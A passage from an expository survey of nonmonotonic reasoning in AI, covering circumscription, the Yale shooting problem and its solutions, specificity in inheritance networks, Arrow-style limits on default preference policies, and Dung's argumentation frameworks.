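In words, the facts are true, and any predicate P that satisfies the facts in place of "abnormal", and is true only of abnormal things, is true of all of them. Shrinking the set of abnormal things would therefore make at least one fact false. The formula belongs to second-order logic because it quantifies over predicates, and conclusions follow from it by ordinary deduction. The method is nonmonotonic because the formula contains all the facts, so adding a fact changes the formula.

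### Why "flies" has to vary

Suppose the base contains only the rule about birds and the fact that Tweety is a bird, and Tweety is the only individual. There are three models:

| Model | Does Tweety fly? | Is Tweety abnormal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes |

The fourth combination, a normal bird that does not fly, would break the rule. Model 1 is smaller than model 2. It is not smaller than model 3, because they differ in who flies, and only models that are identical except for Ab can be compared. Models 1 and 3 are therefore both minimal, so we cannot conclude whether Tweety flies, only that Tweety is abnormal if and only if it does not fly.

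McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, removed this obstacle by letting chosen predicates vary during the comparison. With Flies allowed to vary, the formula becomes

A(Ab, Flies) ∧ ∀P ∀F [A(P, F) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → Ab(x)) → ∀x (Ab(x) → P(x))]

Now model 1 is smaller than model 3, so it is the only minimal model and Tweety flies. If someone adds the fact that Tweety does not fly, only model 3 remains.

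Choosing which predicates vary takes care. In McCarthy's ostrich example, Flies varies while Bird and Ostrich stay fixed, and it follows that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not ostriches. But if we know only that Tweety is a bird, there is a minimal model in which Tweety is an ostrich, so we can conclude only that Tweety flies or is an ostrich. Letting Ostrich vary as well gives the conclusion that Tweety flies, but also that there are no ostriches unless the knowledge base mentions one. In McCarthy's larger set of axioms, every bird is abnormal in some respect, so if all the classes vary, it follows that there are no birds. Once the base records that Tweety is a canary and Joe is an ostrich, it follows that Tweety can fly and Joe cannot.

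To prove anything with the formula, someone has to find suitable predicates to substitute for P and F. McCarthy describes his choice of F as "wishful thinking", since he substitutes the fliers he wants. The method is legitimate because a bad guess would fail to satisfy the axioms and prove nothing. But the proof for the ostrich example took 27 steps on an interactive proof checker, and he concluded that the reasoning would have to become much more automatic to be practical.

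### Aspects and priorities

With a single Ab predicate, marking penguins as abnormal because they can't fly would also exempt them from the rule that birds have feathers, which should still apply to them. McCarthy therefore applies Ab to numbered "aspects" of an individual, which we can write as Ab₁, Ab₂ and so on. He admits that the aspects are unintuitive and calls this something of a blemish on the theory.

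Separate aspects can conflict. Consider two rules, that things in general do not fly and that birds do:

∀x (¬Ab₁(x) → ¬Flies(x))

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab₂(x) → Flies(x))

Tweety the bird must be abnormal in one of the two aspects. Some minimal models make Tweety abnormal in aspect 1 and others in aspect 2, so we can't conclude that Tweety flies. One repair is to add the sentence "all birds are abnormal in aspect 1", which disables the first rule for birds. Another is prioritized circumscription, which minimizes Ab₂ first and then Ab₁ only as far as that allows. McCarthy explores it briefly in the published version of his paper (1986). Both repairs give the right answer, but only because whoever writes them already knows that the rule about birds should take precedence.

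The conclusions also depend on how the author divides up the aspects. In an example of Reiter's, people normally live in the same city as their spouse, and normally in the same city as their employer. A man's wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. If each rule has its own aspect, circumscription implies that he lives in one of those two cities, because one exception is enough to account for the facts. McCarthy was not entirely satisfied with this, since a man who breaks one of these norms is more likely to break the other. If both rules share an aspect, nothing follows about where he lives.

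These choices also need updating. In McCarthy's scheme, each new kind of flightless bird requires two axioms, and someone must also add it to the list of predicates that may vary. He suggested storing that list in a separate "policy" database because it is not a sentence of the logic.

As in the river puzzle, assuming as little abnormality as possible can be just a convention. McCarthy writes that if a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer need not pay, even if he never mentioned that his bird could fly. But if he wanted the cage for a penguin, he can't complain that the builder wasted money on a top. This convention would work even if most pet birds could not fly. A program that predicts what will happen in the world cannot rely on a convention, and circumscription's best-known difficulty arose in prediction.

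### Load, wait, shoot

A knowledge base about actions must describe what each action changes. Ordinary deduction also requires a statement for each thing the action does not change, for example that John is still awake after eating breakfast. The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969, is how to avoid writing all these statements.

McCarthy proposed assuming that facts persist unless something is abnormal, and then minimizing abnormality. In *Default non-monotonic logic*, Mott compares the general idea to what Bertrand Russell called "cosmic laziness", the principle that nothing changes unless it has to.

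Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the proposal on a very short story. A person is alive, someone loads a gun, a little time passes, and someone fires the gun at him. Later writers call the victim Fred, and the example became known as the Yale shooting problem, after its authors' university. It has four axioms:

1. Holds(alive, S₀): Fred is alive in the starting situation, S₀.
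2. ∀s Holds(loaded, Result(load, s)): after someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. ∀s (Holds(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ Holds(dead, Result(shoot, s))): if the gun is loaded, shooting is abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive, and he is dead afterwards.
4. ∀f ∀e ∀s (Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → Holds(f, Result(e, s))): any fact f that holds before an event e still holds after it, unless e is abnormal with respect to f.

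S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. Working forward in time, we assume at each step that nothing is abnormal unless an axiom requires it. At S₁, Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. No axiom covers waiting, so both are still true at S₂. Axiom 3 then makes the shot abnormal, and Fred is dead at S₃.

We can also start at the end of the story and assume that the shot is not abnormal, so that Fred survives it. Axiom 3 then implies that the gun was not loaded at S₂. But it was loaded at S₁, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal, and the gun became unloaded while nothing was happening.

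| | After loading (S₁) | After waiting (S₂) | After shooting (S₃) | What is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | Alive, loaded | Alive, loaded | Dead | The shot, for Fred's being alive |
| Unintended model | Alive, loaded | Alive, not loaded | Alive | The wait, for the gun's being loaded |

Both models satisfy all four axioms, and each has one abnormality. A smaller model would have none, which is impossible because if the wait is normal, the gun stays loaded and axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. Neither model is smaller than the other, since their abnormalities are different. Counting abnormalities would not help, because each model has one. Circumscription therefore yields only that Fred is alive or dead at the end.

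The same thing happens in default logic. Hanks and McDermott kept the four axioms and replaced minimization with a default rule that has no prerequisite:

: ¬Ab(f, e, s) / ¬Ab(f, e, s)

If we apply this rule to the wait first, the gun stays loaded and the rule can no longer apply to the shot. If we apply it to the shot first, it can no longer apply to the wait. This gives two extensions, one for each model. The two rules in the Nixon example plainly have opposite conclusions. Here a single normal rule conflicts with itself through the axioms, so a program that looked for pairs of rules with opposite conclusions would not find the conflict.

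### The case against the logics

Hanks and McDermott drew a much wider conclusion than that McCarthy's axioms needed work. Their argument has five steps.

1. A logic represents a kind of reasoning adequately only if natural axioms yield the conclusions that people intend. A conclusion counts only if it holds in every minimal model or extension, because the logic provides no way to single one out.
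2. People conclude that Fred dies, and this does not follow from the natural axioms.
3. The fault does not lie in one formalism. It appears in circumscription, in Reiter's logic and in McDermott and Doyle's, and also with a different representation of time.
4. The intended model is the one in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. None of the three logics can express this preference, because it depends on the order of events.
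5. Someone could build the preference into a more powerful logic. But then the preference would be the real theory of reasoning about time, and the logic would merely restate it.

They concluded that the result made it doubtful that a simple extension of classical logic could capture everyday default reasoning. In their view, circumscription axioms usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

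Step 1 is too strong if it means that every problem should have a single minimal model. McCarthy points out in his *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), a response to an earlier report by Hanks and McDermott, that he never wanted one in the case of Nixon. If Republicans are normally conservative and Quakers normally affirm instead of swearing oaths, circumscription gives Nixon both traits and leaves his pacifism open, as it should. This is a fair defence in Nixon's case but not in Fred's, where people do expect an answer.

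McCarthy was also surprised by such general pessimism on so little evidence. He argued that to show logic could not handle this kind of reasoning, one would have to find a general property of the reasoning that logical systems lack, as researchers had once done with nonmonotonicity. Different axioms might be enough, perhaps ones that treated causes as objects.

Step 4 was already in doubt when the paper appeared, because Lifschitz had devised a form of circumscription that minimizes abnormality one point at a time, in an order specified by whoever writes the axioms. Hanks and McDermott discuss this method and answer it in step 5.

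McDermott later rejected the whole approach in "A Critique of Pure Reason", which *Computational Intelligence* published in 1987 with comments from other researchers. He criticized logicism, which Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, describes as the view that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. Reichgelt (1987) lists McDermott among its former adherents. In *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (1982), McDermott had offered a logical analysis of the frame problem. Doyle, his co-author on nonmonotonic logic, largely agreed with the critique's observations. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, mentioned ex-Communists and defrocked priests, but conceded that McDermott was too reasonable to fit the type fully.

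In one of McDermott's examples, somebody sees an empty soda cup and works out how it came to be there. This is not deduction, since the cup does not entail its history. McCarthy accepts the point in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), but replies that deduction is still an essential part of such reasoning. He also concedes that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know independently of how they will use it, which was the central aim of the logicist programme. He nevertheless thought that there was no real alternative to logic, and that anyone who invented a general language for common sense would end up reintroducing most of it.

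The soda cup shows that a reasoner needs more than deduction, but not that a knowledge base should do without a definition of what follows from its statements. Fred's case is more relevant to that question, and McCarthy reported that his group had already found two solutions to that case.

### Preferring later abnormalities

The most direct reply is to adopt the preference that Hanks and McDermott had identified. Yoav Shoham developed one logic that does this, and Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence* (1986) develops another by changing how circumscription orders models. In Kautz's terms, a "clipping" occurs when a fact stops holding. Model M is at least as good as model N if, for every clipping in M, N has either the same clipping or an earlier one that M lacks. The unintended model has a clipping during the wait that the intended model lacks, so the intended model is better, and it follows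 that Fred dies.

Kautz gives the main objection himself. He parks his car in the morning and later looks out of his office window to find it gone. By his definition, the car must have been there until the last possible moment before he looked. That is unreasonable, since a thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after he parked. Preferring late changes works for predicting the effects of known actions, because causes come before their effects, but it works poorly when we reason backwards from a surprise. Sometimes there is also no best model. If we know only that some fact will stop holding at some time, a model in which it stops later is always preferred.

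### Minimizing causes instead of changes

*Temporal Projection and Explanation* lists many replies, including causal solutions that Brian Haugh and Lifschitz each published in 1987. In Lifschitz's version, the axioms state what each action causes, and a fact changes only if an action causes it to change. We then minimize the causal relations instead of the changes.

This removes the trade-off between the wait and the shot. "Shooting a loaded gun causes death" is a general statement, true even if nobody ever fires a loaded gun. For the gun to become unloaded during the wait, waiting would have to cause unloading. That would add a causal relation without removing any, so the unintended model is no longer minimal. The method assumes that the author can list what every action causes, which is harder when actions have indirect effects, as when moving a table also moves the cup on it.

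### Changing what varies

Baker (1991), in *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus*, keeps McCarthy's axioms almost unchanged. He holds fixed which facts are true in each situation and lets the function Result vary, so models can differ in which situation an action leads to. He also adds an axiom that every consistent combination of facts exists as a situation, whether or not anyone ever reaches it.

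In the unintended model, waiting leads to a situation with an unloaded gun. By the added axiom, there is also a situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. If we change the model so that waiting leads there instead, the wait is no longer abnormal. The shot that follows is now abnormal, but axiom 3 already made shooting abnormal in every situation with a loaded gun, so this adds no new abnormality. The new model therefore has strictly less abnormality, and the unintended one is not minimal.

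This changes circumscription less than Kautz's approach does, and it does not build in a preference about time. But the axiom about situations is easy to write only for simple stories. In general it takes a third-order formula, one level above the second-order logic that circumscription already needs. The choice of what to vary is also far from obvious. Letting the facts vary allowed the gun to become unloaded on its own, though it is a natural choice because the facts are what we want to know.

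### Rules that run one way

Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out a gap in the case against default logic. Hanks and McDermott tested a default rule about abnormality, not Reiter's own rule that an object keeps a property if that is consistent. Reiter's rule does give two extensions if "a shot from a loaded gun kills" is an ordinary implication, because we can use the implication in reverse, from Fred's survival to an unloaded gun. But in answer set programming, rules run in only one direction:

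```
loaded(1).
alive(1).
loaded(2) :- loaded(1), not -loaded(2).
alive(2)  :- alive(1),  not -alive(2).
alive(3)  :- alive(2),  not -alive(3).
-alive(3) :- loaded(2).
```

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for the times after loading, waiting and shooting. In the program's only answer set, Fred is dead at time 3. Assuming his survival no longer gives any reason to think that the gun was unloaded.

The drawback is that the program cannot infer that the gun was unloaded even when that inference would be right. If we learn that Fred survived and add the line "alive(3).", the program derives both that he is alive and that he is not, so it has no consistent answer set.

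### A solution in ordinary logic

Other researchers found they did not need nonmonotonic logic here. Schubert, in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, credits Andrew Haas with the idea of writing axioms that state what a change requires. In Lifschitz's example, if Bob was not in the room before and is there now, he must have entered. If we know that Carol did not enter, ordinary deduction shows that she is still outside.

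In 1991 Reiter combined such axioms with those about effects, so that each changeable fact has a single "successor state axiom". The story about Fred needs two:

Holds(loaded, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ Holds(loaded, s)

Holds(alive, Result(a, s)) ↔ Holds(alive, s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Holds(loaded, s))

Under the first equivalence, the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it or it was already loaded. Under the second, Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun. Given that loading, waiting and shooting are different actions, it follows, without comparing minimal models, that the gun is loaded after the wait and that Fred dies.

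With 100 changeable facts and 50 actions, describing what stays the same could take nearly 5,000 separate statements, while Reiter's approach takes 100 axioms. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, notes that this approach solves only the problem of representation. A program still has to infer, fact by fact and action by action, what has stayed the same.

The "if and only if" in each axiom is justified only if its author has thought of everything that can change the fact. If someone adds the action of unloading the gun, the first axiom becomes false and has to be rewritten. If a witness reports that Fred is alive, the report contradicts the axioms, and because the logic is monotonic, adding the report cannot withdraw the conclusion that he is dead. The author still makes the defeasible inference from "these are the causes I know of" to "these are all the causes",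 but makes it before the program starts.

### What the author has to know already

Someone can write the axioms without knowing the answer to every question. After writing successor state axioms for one gun, they can ask about a hundred guns, or about a long series of loadings and shots that nobody has worked through by hand. They can do the same with birds, once they have decided which predicates vary and which rules take priority.

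But everyone who proposed a solution to the Yale shooting problem knew beforehand that Fred should die, and a method that let him live would not have counted as a solution. Passing this test therefore says little about how a method will handle the next case, as Kautz's car example shows. In this respect the fifth step of Hanks and McDermott's argument has held up better than the fourth. Researchers found several ways to express the right preference, but each time they justified it by what they knew about time, causes or guns, not by the logic.

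How much this matters depends on the kind of knowledge a method requires. To write that loading a gun makes it loaded, or that waiting does not unload it, an author needs to know about guns, which is the kind of knowledge a knowledge base is meant to store. To decide that Result should vary while the facts stay fixed, or that two rules should share an aspect, the author has to know how minimization will treat the axioms, which usually means working out the minimal models and checking whether they look right. McCarthy had hoped for a common database of everyday facts that programmers could use without knowing how the facts were expressed. Causal and successor state axioms come closer to this than circumscription does, because writing them mostly requires knowledge about the world.

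## When rules conflict: specificity, defeat and argument

In the penguin examples so far, "no penguin flies" was a strict rule, so it overrode the default rule about birds. But many rules about subclasses have exceptions too. If "penguins do not fly" is also a default rule, Reiter's logic gives two extensions for Tweety the penguin, as it does for Nixon. Yet nobody finds Tweety's case as puzzling as Nixon's, because all penguins are birds, so whoever wrote the rule about penguins had already taken the rule about birds into account.

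Specificity is the principle that a rule about a narrower class overrides a rule about a wider one. The priorities come from the classes, so nobody has to enter them by hand, as prioritized circumscription requires. A program still needs a definition of "narrower" that it can apply.

### The shortest path

Work on this problem began with inheritance networks, diagrams in which links connect individuals to classes, and classes to wider classes and to properties. Subclasses and members inherit a class's properties unless a link lower in the network blocks them. FRL (1977) and NETL (1979) were two early systems. If every class has only one parent, a program can start at the individual, climb link by link, and accept the first answer it finds. If a class can have several parents, different paths may lead to opposite answers, in which case NETL preferred the shortest path.

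Three links make up the penguin triangle: penguins are birds, birds typically fly, and penguins typically do not fly. If Tweety is a penguin, there are two paths:

- Tweety → penguin → does not fly (two links)
- Tweety → penguin → bird → flies (three links)

The shorter path gives the right answer. If someone also enters "Tweety is a bird", which already followed from the other links, this creates a third path, Tweety → bird → flies. That path also has two links, so the program now has a tie between opposite answers. If the network instead lists Tweety as an emperor penguin and emperor penguins as penguins, the path to "does not fly" has three links. The redundant link still gives a path of two links to "flies", so the program wrongly concludes that Tweety flies.

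Redundant links are hard to keep out of a large network because one person may correctly record Tweety as a bird and another, also correctly, as an emperor penguin.

### Defining "more specific"

In the mid-1980s David Touretzky replaced path length with an ordering of classes. For Tweety, penguins are more specific than birds if some path runs from Tweety through penguins to birds. Adding a direct link from Tweety to birds does not remove that path, so the rule about penguins takes precedence in every version of the network above. The ordering is only partial, however. No path runs from Quakers to Republicans or back, so neither rule about Nixon overrides the other.

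This definition applies only to networks. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, gives one that works for rules containing any formula of first-order logic. He treats each default rule as a hypothesis that we may assume if it is consistent with the facts. An explanation of a conclusion is a set of such hypotheses that entails the conclusion when we add the facts. For Tweety the penguin there are two:

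- D₁ = {Bird(tweety) → Flies(tweety)} explains g₁, that Tweety flies.
- D₂ = {Penguin(tweety) → ¬Flies(tweety)} explains g₂, that Tweety does not fly.

To compare them, Poole separates facts that hold in every case, such as "all penguins are birds", from facts that happen to hold in this one, such as "Tweety is a penguin". He sets the second kind aside and considers what might have been true instead. Let N be the facts of the first kind. The first explanation is more general than the second if there is some possible fact p such that

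- p, N and D₁ together entail g₁,
- p, N and D₂ together do not entail g₂, and
- p, N and D₂ together do not entail g₁.

In other words, p is enough to make the first explanation work but not the second. The last condition excludes facts that imply g₁ without D₁, such as g₁ itself.

If p is "Tweety is a bird", D₁ lets us conclude that Tweety flies, but D₂ lets us conclude nothing about flying. The explanation about birds is therefore more general. The reverse comparison needs a fact that is enough for D₂ but not for D₁. "Tweety is a penguin" is enough for both, because penguins are birds, and "Tweety does not fly" fails the last condition. The explanation about penguins is therefore strictly more specific, and we should prefer it.

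Poole overlooks that the definition needs a restriction on p. If p can be a disjunction, "Tweety is a penguin or does not fly" meets all three conditions for the reverse comparison. Each explanation is then more general than the other, so neither is preferred. One way to avoid this is to limit p to one or more statements that an individual has or lacks a property, joined by "and".

With that restriction, the comparison works for Maureen, the student for whom Reiter and Criscuolo had to rewrite the rule about adults. Being a student is enough for both explanations, while being an adult is enough only for the one in which she has a job. We therefore conclude that she has no job. Whoever writes the rule about adults does not need to know that students are an exception.

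However, preferences about two separate matters may not combine into a preference about both. Suppose Maureen owns Tweety the penguin. We prefer the explanations for her having no job and for Tweety not flying. But if we knew only that Maureen was a student and that Tweety did not fly, the two specific rules would still explain "no job and no flying", while the two general rules would not explain "a job and flying". The combined specific explanation therefore counts as more general too, and we have no preference between the two combined explanations. Poole gives an abstract example with this structure and concedes that the result seems unintuitive.

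### Elephants and chaplains

By 1987, several inheritance systems correctly handled both redundant links and the Nixon diamond. Touretzky, Horty and Thomason found in *A Clash of Intuitions* that these systems still disagreed about networks with only a few nodes. The paper's best examples are two networks with identical shapes.

| | Clyde | George |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a class that is an exception | Royal elephants, typically not grey | Chaplains, who typically don't drink beer |
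| Also belongs to | African elephants | Marines |
| Both classes fall under | Elephants, typically grey | Men, who typically drink beer |
| What seems right | Clyde is not grey | Hard to say |

In Touretzky's original system, the rule about royal elephants overrides the rule about elephants only on a path that runs through royal elephants or takes a redundant shortcut past them. The path from Clyde through African elephants does neither, so Clyde's colour is undecided. Sandewall thought this too strict. In his view, Clyde is not grey, because African elephants are grey only because elephants in general are, and royal elephants are a known exception to that rule.

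Sandewall's argument is convincing for Clyde. It also implies that George does not drink beer, which is much less clear. Marines and chaplains both differ from the typical man, and may differ even more from each other. As Touretzky and colleagues point out, the most useful missing fact is what share of marines drink beer. If that share is far higher than the share of chaplains who abstain, we would do better to assume that George drinks beer.

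No policy that considers only the links can give different answers for Clyde and George. The network's designer could add a direct link from marines to beer drinking. This link would be redundant for marines in general, since they already inherit the property from men, but under Sandewall's policy it would make George's case undecided. So some redundant links carry information, and the designer has to know which ones.

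The three researchers list other disagreements:

- **Ambiguity that spreads.** Suppose pacifists are typically anti-military, football fans are typically not, and Nixon is a football fan. A skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about his pacifism. One kind of skeptic then treats the argument from pacifism as gone and concludes that Nixon is not anti-military. Another reasons that he might be a pacifist, and so leaves this question open as well.
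- **The direction of inference.** If properties flow down from class to subclass, a subclass agrees with its parent unless there is an explicit exception. If a program instead builds arguments upward from each class, it can accept a set of beliefs in which Republican Quakers are pacifists but Californian Republican Quakers are not, although no link sets the Californians apart.
- **What counts as inconsistent.** "Elephants are typically grey" and "elephants are typically not grey" are contradictory as descriptions of the typical elephant, and Touretzky's system rejects them. Reiter's logic accepts both as default rules, and may conclude that some elephants are grey and others are not.

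Touretzky and colleagues suggest that there may be no single best system, just as there are alternative logics. That seems right for the direction of inference, since downward reasoners have the clear advantage of keeping classes and subclasses in agreement, while upward reasoners can sometimes reach a conclusion about a subclass even when its parent is ambiguous. George's case is different, because counting the marines who drink beer would probably settle the disagreement. Schlechta and Makinson extended the discussion in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance* and also found problems in quite simple diagrams.

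### Can one policy settle every conflict?

Specificity is only one reason to prefer a conclusion, and it can conflict with others. The narrowest class may have the poorest statistics, as with the magpies. Moral considerations can also conflict with statistics, as when a bank could predict loan defaults by neighbourhood but the law forbids it to refuse loans on that basis.

Doyle (1988), in *On Universal Theories of Defaults*, explains why an author cannot remove all conflicts between rules in advance. Suppose that accountants are mild-mannered, members of the Hell's Angels motorcycle club are rough-mannered, and Bill is both an accountant and a Hell's Angel. Common sense covers common situations, so it includes no rule about people like Bill. Knowledge bases that combine the views of several experts also inherit their disagreements. Finding every conflict in advance would also mean analysing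 every case beforehand, which default rules are meant to avoid.

Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, ask whether a general policy could resolve such conflicts automatically. They treat each consideration as a ranking of models, which may leave some pairs uncompared. Circumscription, for example, ranks models with less abnormality higher. The policy has to combine all the rankings into one. A conclusion then follows if it is true in every model that fits the facts and is not ranked below another model that fits them.

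This is like an election in which the considerations are the voters and the models are the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no voting method can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more candidates. Doyle and Wellman adapt his conditions as follows:

1. **Collective rationality.** The policy works for any set of rankings, and its result is consistent in the sense that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
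2. **Unanimity.** If at least one consideration favours A over B and none favours B over A, the policy ranks A above B.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the policy ranks A and B depends only on how the considerations rank A and B, not on any third model.
4. **No dictator.** No single consideration gets its way on every pair of models regardless of the others.
5. **Conflict resolution.** If any consideration compares A and B, the policy ranks one above the other or declares a tie.

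No policy satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three models. Majority voting, for example, can violate the first. Suppose one consideration ranks the models A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so the majority ranking is circular.

Doyle and Wellman show that default rules can produce badly behaved rankings, even if every rule is of Reiter's normal kind. They construct six such rules that rank three belief states in all six possible orders.

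### Which condition to give up

Unanimity is hard to reject, because it would be strange to reverse a preference that nothing opposes. The other conditions are all open to question.

Giving up conflict resolution means leaving some conflicts undecided, as a skeptic does with Nixon. Doyle and Wellman object that this can be irrational. In their example, a donkey prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay, but the hay is near and the apples are far away. If the donkey refuses to decide, it will starve. This is a good argument against indecision about actions, but a weaker one against indecision about beliefs. The donkey can pick a meal without judging which is better, and a database can answer "unknown" about Nixon without harm.

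Accepting a dictator means putting the considerations in a fixed order of priority. Each case is then settled by the first consideration that favors one option over another, much as we alphabetize words by their first letter and then their second. Prioritized circumscription works broadly like this. The drawback is that the first consideration prevails even if all the others favor a different option. Anyone who adds a new consideration must also fit it into the order. Several solutions to the Yale shooting problem did this by placing causes or the order of events above the existing criteria.

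The economist Amartya Sen showed that letting different considerations rule in different areas does not always work either. Suppose one consideration decides between A and B and ranks A above B, while another decides between C and D and ranks C above D. If all considerations rank B above C and D above A, the result is again a circle, with A above B, B above C, C above D, and D above A.

The third condition is the most controversial in the theory of voting. Many AI programs already violate it, because they compare only the alternatives they have explicitly generated. If we give it up, a consideration's effect on the result may no longer match the preferences it represents. If we instead give up the consistency part of the first condition, we can use majority voting, but more models may then count as best, so fewer conclusions follow.

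Another solution is to use numerical scores. If we know how strongly each consideration favours each model, on a common scale, we can add up the weighted scores. Arrow's theorem does not apply, since it covers only rankings. Rich and the other defenders of probability would see this as a good reason to use numbers, but Doyle and Wellman doubt that designers will want to assign a number to every model.

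The theorem rules out the hope that many people could keep adding rules and criteria to a knowledge base while a fixed policy resolved every new conflict sensibly and nobody ever had to revise the priorities. It does not count against specificity in the penguin triangle, because specificity avoids the problem by leaving cases like Nixon's undecided.

### An elephant with exceptions

Exceptions also make it less clear what a class is. In many inheritance networks, a lower link can cancel any inherited property. A three-legged elephant is then easy to represent as an elephant with "has four legs" cancelled. Brachman (1985), in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, argues that this convenience has a serious drawback. The title comes from a riddle that asks what is big and grey, has a trunk and lives in the trees. The answer is an elephant, and the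 teller lied about the trees.

If a program can cancel every property, calling something an elephant guarantees nothing about it. It could record a teapot as an elephant and then cancel the legs, ears, skin and the property of being alive, and nothing in the network would make this an error.

Brachman is most concerned about composite descriptions, whose meanings depend on their parts and how those parts fit together. For example, a program should be able to work out that anything matching "a polygon with exactly three sides" is a triangle, and that every triangle matches that description. If having three sides is merely typical of triangles, neither inference is safe, because there could be four-sided triangles and three-sided polygons that are not triangles.

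The natural reply is to keep definitions separate from defaults. Horty and Thomason (1988), in *Mixing Strict and Defeasible Inheritance*, accept that a network with only defeasible links cannot represent definitions, and develop a theory of networks with both strict and defeasible links. "All elephants are mammals" can then be a strict link, and "elephants are typically grey" a defeasible one. Because strict links cannot be cancelled, something that is not a mammal, such as a teapot, cannot be an elephant.

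This answers the objection about the teapot without requiring a complete definition of "elephant", which few people could give. It only partly solves the problem of recognition, because knowing that all elephants are mammals does not help a program identify an elephant. For that, the author needs a strict condition that is also sufficient, like the one for triangles. The author must also decide correctly which links are strict. "All mammals bear live young" can look like part of a definition, but entering it as a strict link produces a contradiction when someone adds the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs.

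### Two kinds of defeater

Specificity helps only when two rules support opposite conclusions, but new information can also remove the support for a conclusion without supporting its opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock distinguished these cases while developing an idea of the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A defeater is information that overturns a defeasible conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater breaks the link between the conclusion and the reason for it.

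Suppose a vase looks red, and we conclude that it is red. If the potter then tells us that she glazed it white, we have a rebutting defeater. If we instead learn that a red lamp is shining on the vase, an example Pollock often used, we have an undercutting defeater. The lamp is no evidence that the vase is some other colour, because red vases also look red in red light, but it does mean that we should stop relying on how the vase looks.

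Some of the logics described earlier can express this distinction. In McCarthy's system, stating that Tweety is abnormal in the relevant aspect blocks the rule about birds without implying that Tweety cannot fly. Reiter and Criscuolo's rewritten rule about adults works similarly for students. Normal default rules cannot do this directly, because once we believe a rule's condition, we can block the rule only by establishing that its conclusion is false.

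Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If we learn that the red lamp was switched off, the vase's appearance is once again a reason to believe that it is red. With long chains of reasons and defeaters, it can be hard to tell which conclusions we should still hold. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) presents cases that he thought all existing theories, including his own, tended to handle incorrectly.

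### Arguments and attacks

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) simplified the problem by ignoring what arguments contain and considering only which arguments attack which. An argumentation framework is therefore a set of arguments and a list of attacks, which we can draw as a graph with arrows.

One of his examples is a dispute between people from two countries at war, whom we can call the northerner and the southerner. It contains three arguments:

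- a: The South is to blame for the lack of negotiations, because it does not recognize the North's government.
- b: The North is to blame, because it does not recognize the South's government either.
- c: The North is justified in refusing recognition, because the South has a terrorist government.

Arguments a and b attack each other, and c attacks b. Nothing attacks c.

An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S contains an attack on each of its attackers. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework, we can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing changes:

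1. F(∅) = {c}. The empty set cannot defend anything, so only arguments without attackers are acceptable.
2. F({c}) = {a, c}. The only attacker of a is b, and c attacks b.
3. F({a, c}) = {a, c}. Nothing changes, so this is the grounded extension.

Argument c reinstates a. Without c, a and b would be tied, and the grounded extension would be empty. The method is also nonmonotonic. If the southerner adds an argument d that attacks c, and nobody answers d, the grounded extension becomes {d}, because c is defeated and a and b are tied again.

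The grounded extension is the cautious choice. In the Nixon diamond, where two arguments attack each other, it is empty. For a credulous reasoner, Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are maximal sets of arguments that do not attack each other and that defend all their members. The Nixon diamond has two preferred extensions, one supporting the conclusion that Nixon is a pacifist and the other that he is not.

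We can apply the same definitions to the question of whether Nixon is anti-military. There are four arguments: that he is a pacifist, that he is not, that he is anti-military because he is a pacifist, and that he is not anti-military because he is a football fan. The first two attack each other, as do the last two, and the argument that he is not a pacifist also attacks the one that relies on his pacifism. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and both questions stay open. This result agrees with the skeptics who let ambiguity spread, but it does not prove them right, because someone with the opposite intuition could choose a different definition of acceptability.

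Dung shows that Reiter's default logic, Pollock's system and logic programming can be seen as forms of argumentation. Reiter's extensions correspond to stable extensions, which are sets of arguments that do not attack each other but together attack every argument outside the set. Some argumentation frameworks have no stable extension. A single argument that attacks itself can prevent one from existing, just as a single self-defeating default rule can leave a knowledge base without an extension. The grounded extension always exists, and in this case it leaves out the self-attacking argument but keeps every argument that has no attacker. Dung therefore rejects the common view that a knowledge base with no stable extension must contain a bug.

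The simplification does not specify where arguments come from or when an attack succeeds. ASPIC+, a framework by Henry Prakken and Sanjay Modgil, builds arguments from premises and from strict and defeasible rules. It allows attacks on uncertain premises, on defeasible conclusions, and on the defeasible steps that lead to them. An ordering of the arguments determines which attacks succeed, and Dung's definitions are then applied to the arguments and the successful attacks.

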